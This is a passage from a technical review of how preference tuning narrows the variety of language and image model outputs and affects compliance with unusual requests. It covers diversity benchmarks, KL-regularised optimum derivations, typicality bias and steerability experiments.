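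Models with narrower outputs could still produce correct answers. On GSM8K, every model found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts for 94% to 97% of the questions. Tuning mostly made the right answer more frequent, but it also made repeated attempts less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but added only 0.4 points for the finished Think model, whose answers rarely differed.

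Stories have no correct answer, so nobody can split the loss of variety this way. The base model's outputs varied more on stories than on any other task, with 6.9 effective outputs out of 16, while both finished models had 2.6. A judge model chose the finished models' stories over the base model's in 97% of comparisons.

Most of that improvement had come by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when the Instruct model's stories already won 93% of comparisons with the base model's. DPO and reinforcement learning added four points and removed about 27% of the remaining variety. The win rate may understate the later improvement because it had little room to rise. Comparing the early and late Instruct models directly would better show how much the stories improved as variety fell.

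### Why a tuned model can offer more usable variety

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety has little practical value unless the outputs are good. They measured "effective semantic diversity", which counts only differences in meaning among outputs that pass a quality threshold. Preference-tuned models, particularly those trained by reinforcement learning, were often less varied on measures that ignored quality. But they had higher effective semantic diversity than base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning.

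This can be true even if tuning narrows the range of good answers. Suppose a base model writes 100 outputs. Ten are usable, and all ten are different. A tuned model writes 90 usable outputs that fall into 25 kinds. The tuned model's usable outputs are much more alike, but its user gets 25 different usable ideas instead of ten.

The result can also depend on how well the prompt suits the base model. In the yield tests by Sorensen and colleagues, tuned models did better than base models when the prompt only described the task, but worse when it included examples. The tuned model may therefore offer more choice to someone who types a plain request. The test with examples is more relevant to the question of what training has removed, because it is a fairer test of what the base model can do.

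### Similar answers within and between models

Two large surveys from 2025 tested finished models but did not compare them with their base models. For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 prompts that should get different answers from different people. They wrote 100, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took the rest from conversations with ChatGPT. They drew ten outputs per prompt from each of 20 tuned models at a temperature of 1. A classifier grouped the outputs, treating two as the same if a user who had seen one would gain little from the other. It agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs.

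Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.8 different answers out of ten, and GPT-4o averaged 2.9. Smaller models often gave more varied answers. Gemma 2 averaged 5.7 with 2 billion parameters and 3.0 with 27 billion. In the Llama 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model averaged 6.7 and the 405-billion-parameter model averaged 3.2.

Some of the small models' variety was of little use. The smallest Llama model scored below the largest on a measure that combines novelty with quality, although the smallest Gemma model scored best of all 20 models. Zhang and colleagues also had eight members of their team answer the 100 prompts the team had written. All eight worked or studied at one institution, which should have made their answers more alike, but their answers still varied more than those of most models.

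In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gathered about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, with 50 answers per request. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, where 1 means identical. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, models from many companies wrote that time is a river.

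Two answers to the same request will always have something in common, so their similarity can exceed 0.8 even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using pairs of answers that responded to one request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the paper identified different ideas. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all pairs exceeded it, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So answers do converge, since pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as a shared topic and style would produce, but the raw similarity exaggerates how much.

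Schaeffer and colleagues found the metaphor of time as a river in 90% of 2,150 responses from 43 of the original models, and in 81% of 750 responses from 15 newer ones. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same request, we can't tell whether the models' answers are less varied than people's or the models have just learned a popular metaphor.

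Neither survey can show how much of the similarity comes from tuning. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and list pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination among the possibilities. Different companies' models could be similar because they were tuned on similar preferences, trained on the same web pages, or trained on one another's outputs.

### Which human choices tuned models predict badly

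Measures of variety don't show which kinds of output have become less likely. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from games. The researchers compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its tuned version, on 10,050 decisions people made while bargaining, judging a seller's claims, negotiating prices or playing repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. For each decision, they read the probability a model gave to each option, rather than having it play, and calculated how well these probabilities matched what people chose.

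The base model predicted people's behaviour better than the tuned model in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, with each pair of models counted at most once per type of game. The prompt format doesn't explain this, because base models still won about five times as often as tuned models whether both received the same plain text or both received the tuned model's chat format. Explicitly telling the tuned models to predict what a human would do didn't help. With that instruction, base models won 105 comparisons on bargaining and negotiation and lost three.

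Tuned models did better in simpler situations. They won about four times as often on single-round games and about twice as often on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of longer games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts predictions towards how people ought to behave. This shift helps with simple choices, where people stay fairly close to the textbook answer, but not with long games, where people return favours and take revenge.

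A general loss of variety wouldn't easily explain why the tuned models improved on the simple games. The results fit better with a shift away from behaviour raters would disapprove of. But the study measured predictions, not generated text, so it doesn't show that a tuned model would fail to write a vengeful character when asked.

### What reward tuning does to image models

Image models can lose variety in a similar way. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "preference mode collapse" for when a model converges on a narrow set of pictures with high reward scores. The paper introduces DivGenBench to measure this, with 3,200 prompts divided equally between faces, artistic styles, layouts, and tones such as dim light or muted colours.

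They started from Flux Dev and tuned it with three existing methods, using a reward model called HPS-v2.1. Each part of the benchmark has its own measure:

- Face similarity is the average similarity between generated faces according to a face-recognition network, so a lower number means more variety.
- Style coverage estimates how much of a collection of real paintings the generated pictures resemble, relative to a separate sample of real paintings.
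- Layout variety measures how differently the objects are placed in pictures made from the same prompt.
- Tonal variety adds up the spread in brightness, contrast and colour saturation.

| Model | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev before this tuning | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
| Tuned with DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
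| Tuned with Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| Tuned with SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 |

Flow-GRPO removed about three quarters of the style coverage and more than half of the tonal variety. DanceGRPO had smaller losses on every measure, and SRPO improved on the original model in three of the four. The reward scores may explain the difference. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO raised the reward, while the SRPO model scored lower on it than the original did. SRPO therefore shows that reward tuning doesn't always narrow a model's outputs, but not that a model can score much higher on this reward without losing variety.

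The choice of reward also affects how much variety is lost. When Chen and colleagues added a second reward for how well a picture matches its prompt, Flow-GRPO's style coverage was 0.133 instead of 0.044, and tonal variety 0.316 instead of 0.168. DanceGRPO also improved on three measures, but its style coverage fell further, to 0.108. Style, layout and tonal variety stayed below the original model's level with both methods.

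Human evaluators noticed the losses too. Twenty of them looked at sets of pictures from five models and chose the model that best reflected the variety the prompts had asked for. On tone, they chose the original Flux Dev 27% of the time, DanceGRPO 10% and Flow-GRPO 8%. One of the five models was the researchers' own remedy, and the evaluators chose it most often on all four dimensions. The researchers also designed the benchmark, so an independent repeat would be useful.

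Only the layout score compares pictures made from the same prompt, so it is the clearest measure of default variety. It fell by 13% with DanceGRPO and by 31% with Flow-GRPO. The other scores compare pictures across prompts that explicitly ask for different faces, styles or tones. If those pictures look alike, the model has probably ignored at least some of the requests.

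## Why preference tuning favours typical outputs

Preference tuning can narrow a model's outputs even when the training works as intended. The usual objective is reward minus a KL penalty, and its optimal solution turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. This is enough to explain default collapse, but it explains overrides only if the reward model also gives low scores to outputs that follow an unusual request.

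### The distribution that training aims for

For a single prompt $x$, call the objective $J(\pi)$: the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Now define a second distribution, which multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

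The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for $r$ and putting the result into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. DPO trains the model toward the same distribution.

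The constant cancels when we compare two outputs, which leaves a simple rule about odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Preference tuning multiplies the starting odds between two outputs by a factor that depends only on their reward gap and $\beta$. A gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 when $\beta = 0.1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.01$. The starting model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, so an output that fine-tuning made rare starts with low odds.

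### How a slim majority becomes a near-certainty

Suppose 55% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of $\log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the tuned model's odds for A at $\beta = 0.1$ are $e^{0.20/0.1}$, or about 7.4 to 1, so it gives A 88% of the time. At $\beta = 0.05$, it gives A 98% of the time.

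The table shows how often the tuned model gives the majority answer, always starting from equal odds.

| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Only $\beta = 1$ reproduces the raters' split, and developers typically use values between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. The paper proves the same result in a slightly different form. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y$ to the only alternative, then

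$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

Tuning therefore raises the raters' preferences to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power.

The KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. In the 55% case, a model that switches from an even split to always answering A gains 0.10 in average reward. The switch raises the KL divergence by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so the penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ is only 0.069. Always answering A therefore scores better than keeping the even split, and the optimum at 88% scores slightly better than either.

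Amplifying a majority can be useful. If 80% of raters pick the right answer to a factual question, a model that always gives that answer is better than one that gives it 80% of the time. Raters disagreed about 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues trained on, and much of that disagreement was probably random error. But the objective also amplifies the majority when raters differ only in taste. If 55% of readers slightly prefer "big" to "large", the optimum at $\beta = 0.05$ nearly eliminates "large".

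Starting odds can offset a reward gap. If the starting model gives A only 10% of the time, the 55% majority raises this to 45% at $\beta = 0.1$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out when a rare output with a high reward overtakes a common one with a lower reward. The two are equally likely when

$$r(y_2) - r(y_1) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)\big)$$

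In the simulated example, one output had a reward of 0.75 and the other had a reward of 1 but was about 6.7 times less likely at the start. According to the formula, the preference should switch at $\beta \approx 0.13$, and in the simulation it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. A weak penalty therefore favours whichever output has the highest reward, which can be a rare one.

### What the KL penalty preserves

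*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum under a KL penalty gives some probability to every output that had some at the start, and describes this as preventing mode collapse. But in the 80% case, the minority answer's probability is only about one in a million when $\beta = 0.1$. A user would almost never see it, so in practice it no longer counts towards coverage.

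The penalty also preserves the ratio between the probabilities of outputs with equal rewards, and GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this holds for any value of $\beta$. If a model compares time to a river 100 times as often as to a thief, and raters like both metaphors equally, the optimum keeps that ratio. Tuning with equal rewards therefore can't restore an option that pretraining or supervised fine-tuning made rare, even with a weaker penalty.

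The starting odds also prevent the tuned model from matching people's preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that this happens even if the reward model represents those preferences perfectly and $\beta = 1$. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, but the starting model produces B 99 times as often as A. The tuned odds for A are then $1.5 \times 1/99$, so the tuned model produces A about 1.5% of the time. The paper uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the tuned model almost entirely ignores a preference.

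To test whether starting odds are this lopsided, Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses to the same prompts and compared their probabilities under two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the relative probabilities of the two responses were close to 0% and 100%, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because the probability of a text shrinks with every added token. Any particular long answer is improbable, but there are far more possible long answers, so the model may still often express the same opinion in other words. Lopsided odds between two exact texts therefore don't show that a viewpoint has become rare.

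Removing the KL penalty would be worse for minority views. Xiao and colleagues note that without it, the best solution gives the majority answer every time, even if the majority is only 51%. They also show that replacing KL with other distance measures from the same family, called f-divergences, doesn't remove the dependence on the starting model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful that these alternatives can keep a model's attempts at a problem varied. The two positions are compatible, since a model can keep more variety without matching people's preferences.

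The penalty can't separately control variety because it combines two quantities:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is higher when the model spreads its probability over more outputs. The other term is higher when the model favours outputs that were likely under the starting model. Both terms have the same weight, $\beta$, so raising $\beta$ to encourage variety also strengthens the preference for those outputs. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to this coupling, and their modified objective gives each term its own weight.

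The KL penalty is especially weak at preventing the loss of rare outputs. If a model drops a group of outputs that made up 1% of its probability, and leaves the proportions of the rest unchanged, the KL divergence is $-\log 0.99 \approx 0.01$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty reduces the reward by about 0.001. A developer could therefore see a small average KL divergence and conclude that the model has barely changed, even though it no longer produces a whole category of unusual outputs.

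### Why the reward may lean towards familiar text

The argument so far applies to whatever kind of answer raters prefer. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that they would tend to prefer typical answers because they have a "typicality bias" towards familiar text. It draws on findings from psychology that people come to like things they have often encountered, and that text seems truer and better when it is easy to process.

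They model the reward as the output's real usefulness plus a bonus for familiarity, with the base model's log-probability as the measure of how familiar a text is:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The last term is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it cancels. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

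$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The exponent is greater than 1 whenever $\alpha$ is positive, so the bias sharpens the starting distribution. Take three equally good jokes with starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If $\alpha = \beta$, the exponent is 2 and the probabilities become 66%, 24% and 11%. If $\alpha = 4\beta$, they become 92%, 7% and 1%. Without the bias, tuning would have left the jokes' proportions alone. (The derivation treats the base model as the starting point. If tuning starts from a fine-tuned model instead, the bonus multiplies that model's probabilities by the base model's, raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$.)

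To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, and computed each response's average log-probability per token under each of two large base models. They then used logistic regression to test whether the difference in log-probability predicted which response was rated more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07.

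A response that was one standard deviation more typical than its rival had about 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of being preferred, or a 59% to 60% chance. When the analysis covered all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, $\alpha$ was slightly lower, at 0.46 to 0.49. But a one-standard-deviation difference had a larger effect, multiplying the odds by about 1.8, because typicality varied more among these pairs.

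The theory uses the log-probability of the whole response, but the regression used the average per token, so these values of $\alpha$ must be divided by the number of tokens before they go into the exponent. At $\beta = 0.1$, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 gives an exponent of $1 + 0.57/(0.1 \times 100) \approx 1.06$ for responses of 100 tokens. Without the division, the exponent would be 6.7, which would eliminate almost everything except the most typical response. The bias still matters at 1.06, because whole responses can differ enormously in probability. If a reward model learns the bias at the estimated strength, a typicality advantage of one standard deviation multiplies the tuned odds by $1.42^{10}$, or about 33, at $\beta = 0.1$.

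Some of the estimated $\alpha$ could also reflect a preference for clarity. Zhang, Yu and colleagues controlled for correctness, but clear and grammatical writing is more predictable to a language model, and raters have good reasons to prefer it.

They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and scored them with five smaller base models. The preferred response was the more probable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. This suggests the tendency is widespread, but it is weaker evidence of a bias because these comparisons didn't control for correctness. GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so that dataset's results may not reflect human taste.

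### What happens to an atypical request

Suppose a user asks for a story with an unhappy ending. The starting model writes one 80% of the time and otherwise writes the usual happy ending, so the odds of compliance are 4 to 1. For simplicity, assume that all unhappy stories have one reward and all happy stories have another. If the reward model scores the unhappy stories 0.3 lower than the happy ones, the odds at $\beta = 0.1$ become $4 \times e^{-3} \approx 0.2$, and compliance falls to 17%. If it scores them 0.3 higher, compliance rises to 99%.

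| Reward for complying, relative to not complying | Raters who would prefer the faithful story | Starts at 80%, β = 0.1 | Starts at 80%, β = 0.05 | Starts at 20%, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 43% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| −0.1 | 48% | 60% | 35% | 8% |
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| +0.1 | 52% | 92% | 97% | 40% |
| +0.3 | 57% | 99% | 99.9% | 83% |

The same amplification that causes default collapse can therefore make a model better at following unusual requests. But a small error in the reward is enough to reverse this effect, since a score gap of −0.3 means 43% of raters still prefer the faithful story.

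Typicality bias could cause such an error, but it doesn't always work against the user. Familiarity here is $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the starting model's log-probability of the output $y$ given the prompt $x$. The prompt includes the request, so an unhappy ending is not surprising when the user asks for one. Whether the bias works against the user depends on how the starting model distributes its probability among individual stories.

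Suppose the 80% consists of eighty unhappy stories with a probability of 1% each, while the other 20% is a single stock happy story. The happy story is then 20 times as likely as any unhappy one. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, its familiarity bonus is larger by $0.1 \times \log 20 \approx 0.3$, so compliance falls to 17% (top row of the table). If the model instead had one stock unhappy story with a probability of 80%, the same bias would raise compliance to 94%. Typicality bias is therefore most likely to cause overrides when there are many possible compliant responses and a single, very familiar non-compliant one.

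Raters can also see the request, and a happy ending obviously fails it. If 90% of them prefer the faithful story, its reward is 2.2 higher, which far outweighs a typicality penalty of 0.3. A harmful misranking is more plausible when raters don't check every detail of a long prompt, or when the request is for something they usually mark down, such as a blurred photograph or a rude reply. A reward model could also misrank outputs that its raters would judge correctly, because it was trained on few examples of such requests.

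Real stories within each group would have different rewards, and the exponential favours the highest ones. If the average gap stays at −0.3 but rewards are normally distributed within each group, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for unhappy stories and 0.1 for happy ones, compliance falls only to 47%, because a few unhappy stories have very high rewards. These might be the mildest ones, with endings that are only slightly sad. A simple compliance check would count them as successes even though the model had stopped producing the bleaker endings.

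If every faithful output scores higher than every unfaithful one, tuning to the optimum can only increase compliance, however small $\beta$ is. The theory therefore predicts overrides only where the reward misranks faithful outputs or where training fails to generalise to the request. Default collapse can happen without either problem, because any difference in reward between valid outputs is enough to cause it.

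### Where real training departs from the optimum

The formula gives every prompt its own distribution, which training can adjust without affecting any other prompt. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts, learns from a limited number of examples and stops training before it reaches the optimum. Stopping early can preserve more of the original variety but, as Xiao and colleagues point out, it doesn't change the optimum that training moves toward.

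With DPO, the data may not contain the preference shares that the theory depends on. If each pair has only one judgement, the recorded preference is always 100% to 0%, even when people would split 55% to 45%. Putting $p = 1$ into Slocum and colleagues' formula gives the rejected answer a probability of zero for any $\beta$. In practice, this is prevented because similar pairs may have opposite judgements and training stops before the probabilities reach their limits. Because the DPO loss compares only the two responses in a pair, training can also lower the probability of both and raise the probability of outputs that nobody judged.

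Policy-gradient methods, which include most reinforcement learning for language models, learn from the model's own sampled outputs. Suppose a model complies with a request 0.1% of the time and the reward correctly scores compliance 1 point higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would comply 96% of the time. But with eight samples per prompt, fewer than 1% of groups would contain a compliant output, so the model might never learn to comply. Tuning would then have failed to fix an existing weakness rather than created an override.

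Sampling can also favour common outputs when rewards are equal. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified model trained on reward alone. They show that the odds between outputs $i$ and $j$ change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $p$ is an output's current probability and $a$ is its reward minus the current average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 30% and 20%, the remaining 50% are wrong, and a correct answer earns 1. Both correct answers have $a = 0.5$, but the commoner one gets an update of 0.15 and the rarer one 0.10. The commoner answer pulls ahead, and its growing lead makes the next update more unequal.

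Sinha and colleagues say that this result holds with or without KL regularisation, but a KL penalty changes the objective. With the penalty, the optimum derived above would keep the two correct answers at a ratio of 3 to 2. Their argument therefore applies most directly to recipes without the penalty, such as the final stage of Olmo 3. They also used GRPO with an entropy bonus to train an agent on a small grid with four equally rewarded regions, and it settled on one region. However, the agent starts in a corner, closer to some regions than others, so unequal initial odds of reaching them may explain part of the result.

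Researchers disagree about whether the objective or the optimisation is the main problem. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that reinforcement learning loses diversity because of the direction in which it measures distance from the target distribution. This direction, called reverse KL, heavily penalises a model for producing outputs that are unlikely under the target, but not for omitting some that the target includes. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this common view, arguing that a sufficiently flexible model could match the target using either direction, and that the target is often narrow to begin with. If they are right, better optimisation would make the outputs less varied. Both problems could occur together, since a model may have a narrow target and still miss parts of it.

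The implementation may also differ from the stated objective. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, describe how algorithms vary in the direction of the KL penalty and in how they estimate it. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may in effect penalise the forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, although its designers meant to use the reverse. Its optimum has a different form:

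$$\pi_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Outputs with equal rewards still keep their starting ratio, but small reward gaps have less extreme effects. For two equally likely outputs with a reward gap of 0.2, the better one reaches 81% at $\beta = 0.1$, compared with 88% under the usual penalty. At $\beta = 0.01$, the worse one keeps about 2.4% instead of two in a billion. The enormous odds in the standard formula may therefore not apply to some real training runs.

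In the idealised theory, each prompt has its own distribution, so training on one prompt doesn't change the response to another. In practice it can, and for explicit requests this is the most serious departure from the theory. Dierking and colleagues saw this in their one-sided training, which included RLHF on Llama-3.1 and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. The training questions didn't ask the model to take a particular perspective, so in theory, training on them wouldn't change the response to a prompt that explicitly requests the opposing view.

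The models became less steerable even on topics left out of training, and the loss was greater with a weaker KL penalty for the same number of training steps. When steering failed on multiple-choice questions, the models gave the trained side's answer whichever side the prompt requested. No reward model had ranked the steered answers too low, so these overrides came from how the training generalised.

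Each of these training runs involved only one value. Commercial preference data cover many values and probably include requests for different perspectives, which could limit this kind of spillover. The multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of the letters A and B, also need some caution because the two letters' combined probability fell below 40% in most of the RLHF setups. The models had become less likely to answer with a letter. Steerability also declined in free-form answers, but later in training. Some models that no longer chose the requested option could still argue for it in their own words.

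## Testing language models on unusual requests

Studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often language models fulfil unusual requests. The tests involved questions about values, survey answers, odd formatting rules, deliberately wrong answers and documents containing false claims. Some of the failures clearly come from tuning. Others seem more likely to come from weak ability, and several studies can't separate the two causes because they tested only finished models.

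### How to test for an override

Suppose researchers want to know whether tuning stops a model from writing unhappy endings. They could run a test in five steps:

1. Ask for "a story" many times to find the default ending.
2. Ask for a story with a happy ending.
3. Ask for a story with an unhappy ending, keeping the rest of the wording the same.
4. Show the model one story of each kind and ask which has the unhappy ending.
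5. Repeat the first four steps with the checkpoint from before tuning.

The second step is a control, since a model that is bad at following any request about endings will fail there too. The useful number is the gap between the two success rates:

$$g = \hat s(\text{typical request}) - \hat s(\text{atypical request})$$

Suppose the model complied with 90% of the happy requests and 80% of the unhappy ones before tuning, a gap of 10 points. If it complies with 95% and 50% afterwards, the gap is 45 points, so tuning has widened it by 35 points.

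The fourth step is a recognition question, which helps to distinguish a model that cannot fulfil an unusual request from one that can but does not. The table gives some possible results for a tuned model.

| Complies with "happy" | Complies with "unhappy" | Recognises the unhappy story | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | Yes | No override, whatever the default is |
| 95% | 20% | Yes | Will not: the model knows what fits but gives the typical ending |
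| 95% | 20% | No | Cannot: the earlier checkpoint shows whether tuning caused this |
| 40% | 40% | Yes | Poor at following this kind of request in general |

Recognition is an imperfect check of whether a model can produce a good answer, because a model may recognise a good sonnet but be unable to write one. The check works best when the answer is a choice between options, because recognising the right option and giving it then take almost the same skill.

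Tests of unusual requests should first identify each model's defaults, because a request that is unusual for one model may be normal for another. *ReFormBench* (2026) records the format each model uses when it answers a question without constraints, then asks that model for a different format. Harness-IF, a 2026 test cited in *ReFormBench*, first runs coding agents without the rules to see what they do, then checks whether they follow rules that oppose those habits.

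### Training a model to take one side

Dierking and colleagues came closest to this full design. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students checked them. The questions cover six value dimensions. For example, a question about attitudes to uncertainty asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

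For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, making twelve runs per setup. They used supervised fine-tuning on Llama-3.1, Gemma-4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF on Llama-3.1, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. They trained on about half of the questions and tested on the rest, which included every question about work or family.

The test used three prompts for each question. The default prompt gave no perspective. The steering prompt described one side as a principle and instructed the model to answer by it, even against its own recommendation. The recognition prompt described one side and required the model to identify the answer that expressed it. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the requested answer for both sides, and as recognised only if the model identified the correct answer for both. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores zero on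 steerability, although it complies with half of the steering requests.

| Llama-3.1, averaged over the twelve runs | Takes the trained side by default | Steerable questions | Recognised questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided fine-tuning | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After extra training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated steerability, as much on work and family questions as on the rest. Scoring by answer letters doesn't explain the loss, because in six of the twelve runs the final model still assigned at least 80% of its probability to the letters A and B, and its steerability in those runs was also no higher than 0.9%.

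In the DPO runs, the strength of the KL penalty affected the model's steerability much more than it affected the model's default answers. With a strong penalty (β = 2), GPT-4.1 mini took the trained side by default almost every time but could still be steered on more than 80% of the questions. With a weak penalty (β = 0.05), it took the trained side by default about as often but could be steered on less than 25% of the questions.

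Preference data can still narrow a model's default when the preferences aren't unanimous. In the RLHF experiments, Dierking and colleagues also trained reward models on data in which they had reversed 25% or 45% of the preferences. With the weakest KL penalty, reversing 25% produced as narrow a default as unanimous data did (93% against 92%). Reversing 45% still moved the default, but only to 70%. The reward models trained on the 45% data scored the two answers almost equally and often scored the minority's answer higher, so the odds formula had no consistent gap to amplify.

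Fine-tuning affected answers in the model's own words much less. A judge model rated them from 1 to 7, where 7 means full agreement with the requested side and 4 is neutral. Before training, Llama-3.1 scored 6.28. After fine-tuning, it scored 6.59 when asked for the trained side and 5.12 when asked for the other, still above neutral. The 5.12 average doesn't show whether most answers supported the requested side only weakly or some complied fully while others ignored the request.

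In the RLHF runs, free-form steerability depended more on the length of training than on the KL penalty. Contrary to what one would expect, the model with the stronger penalty (β = 0.1) ended lower, at 4.31, than the model with a much weaker one (β = 0.001), which ended at 5.38. General damage to the model may be part of the reason. The objective compared the two candidate answers only with each other, so nothing kept their combined probability high, and at β = 0.1 the model gave the two answer letters only 13% of its probability.

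These experiments show that preference training can cause overrides, but not how often ordinary training does, because the training signal was deliberately one-sided. Not every experiment started from a base model. GPT-4.1 mini, for instance, was already a finished commercial model and was highly steerable before this extra training, so its developer's own tuning had evidently not destroyed that ability. Each configuration was run only once, so it is unknown how much the results vary by chance.

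### Why recognition training helps

Recognition training started from the fine-tuned Llama models that had lost their steerability. It used the same training questions, but the models only had to identify which answer expressed each side. After a small number of updates, steerability was back above 90%. Free-form steerability rose to 6.63, higher than before any training.

The quick recovery suggests that one-sided training had made the ability hard to reach instead of erasing it. However, the repair didn't work equally well in all twelve runs. In one, the model's preference for the trained side dropped to 35%, and in another the judge accepted only 21% of the free-form answers as valid.

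It is less certain that models stopped complying because they could no longer recognise the right answer. The recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, and both reward choosing the answer that matches a description, so recognition training may have taught the steering task almost directly. The models also recovered on free-form answers, where they had no options to choose from, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

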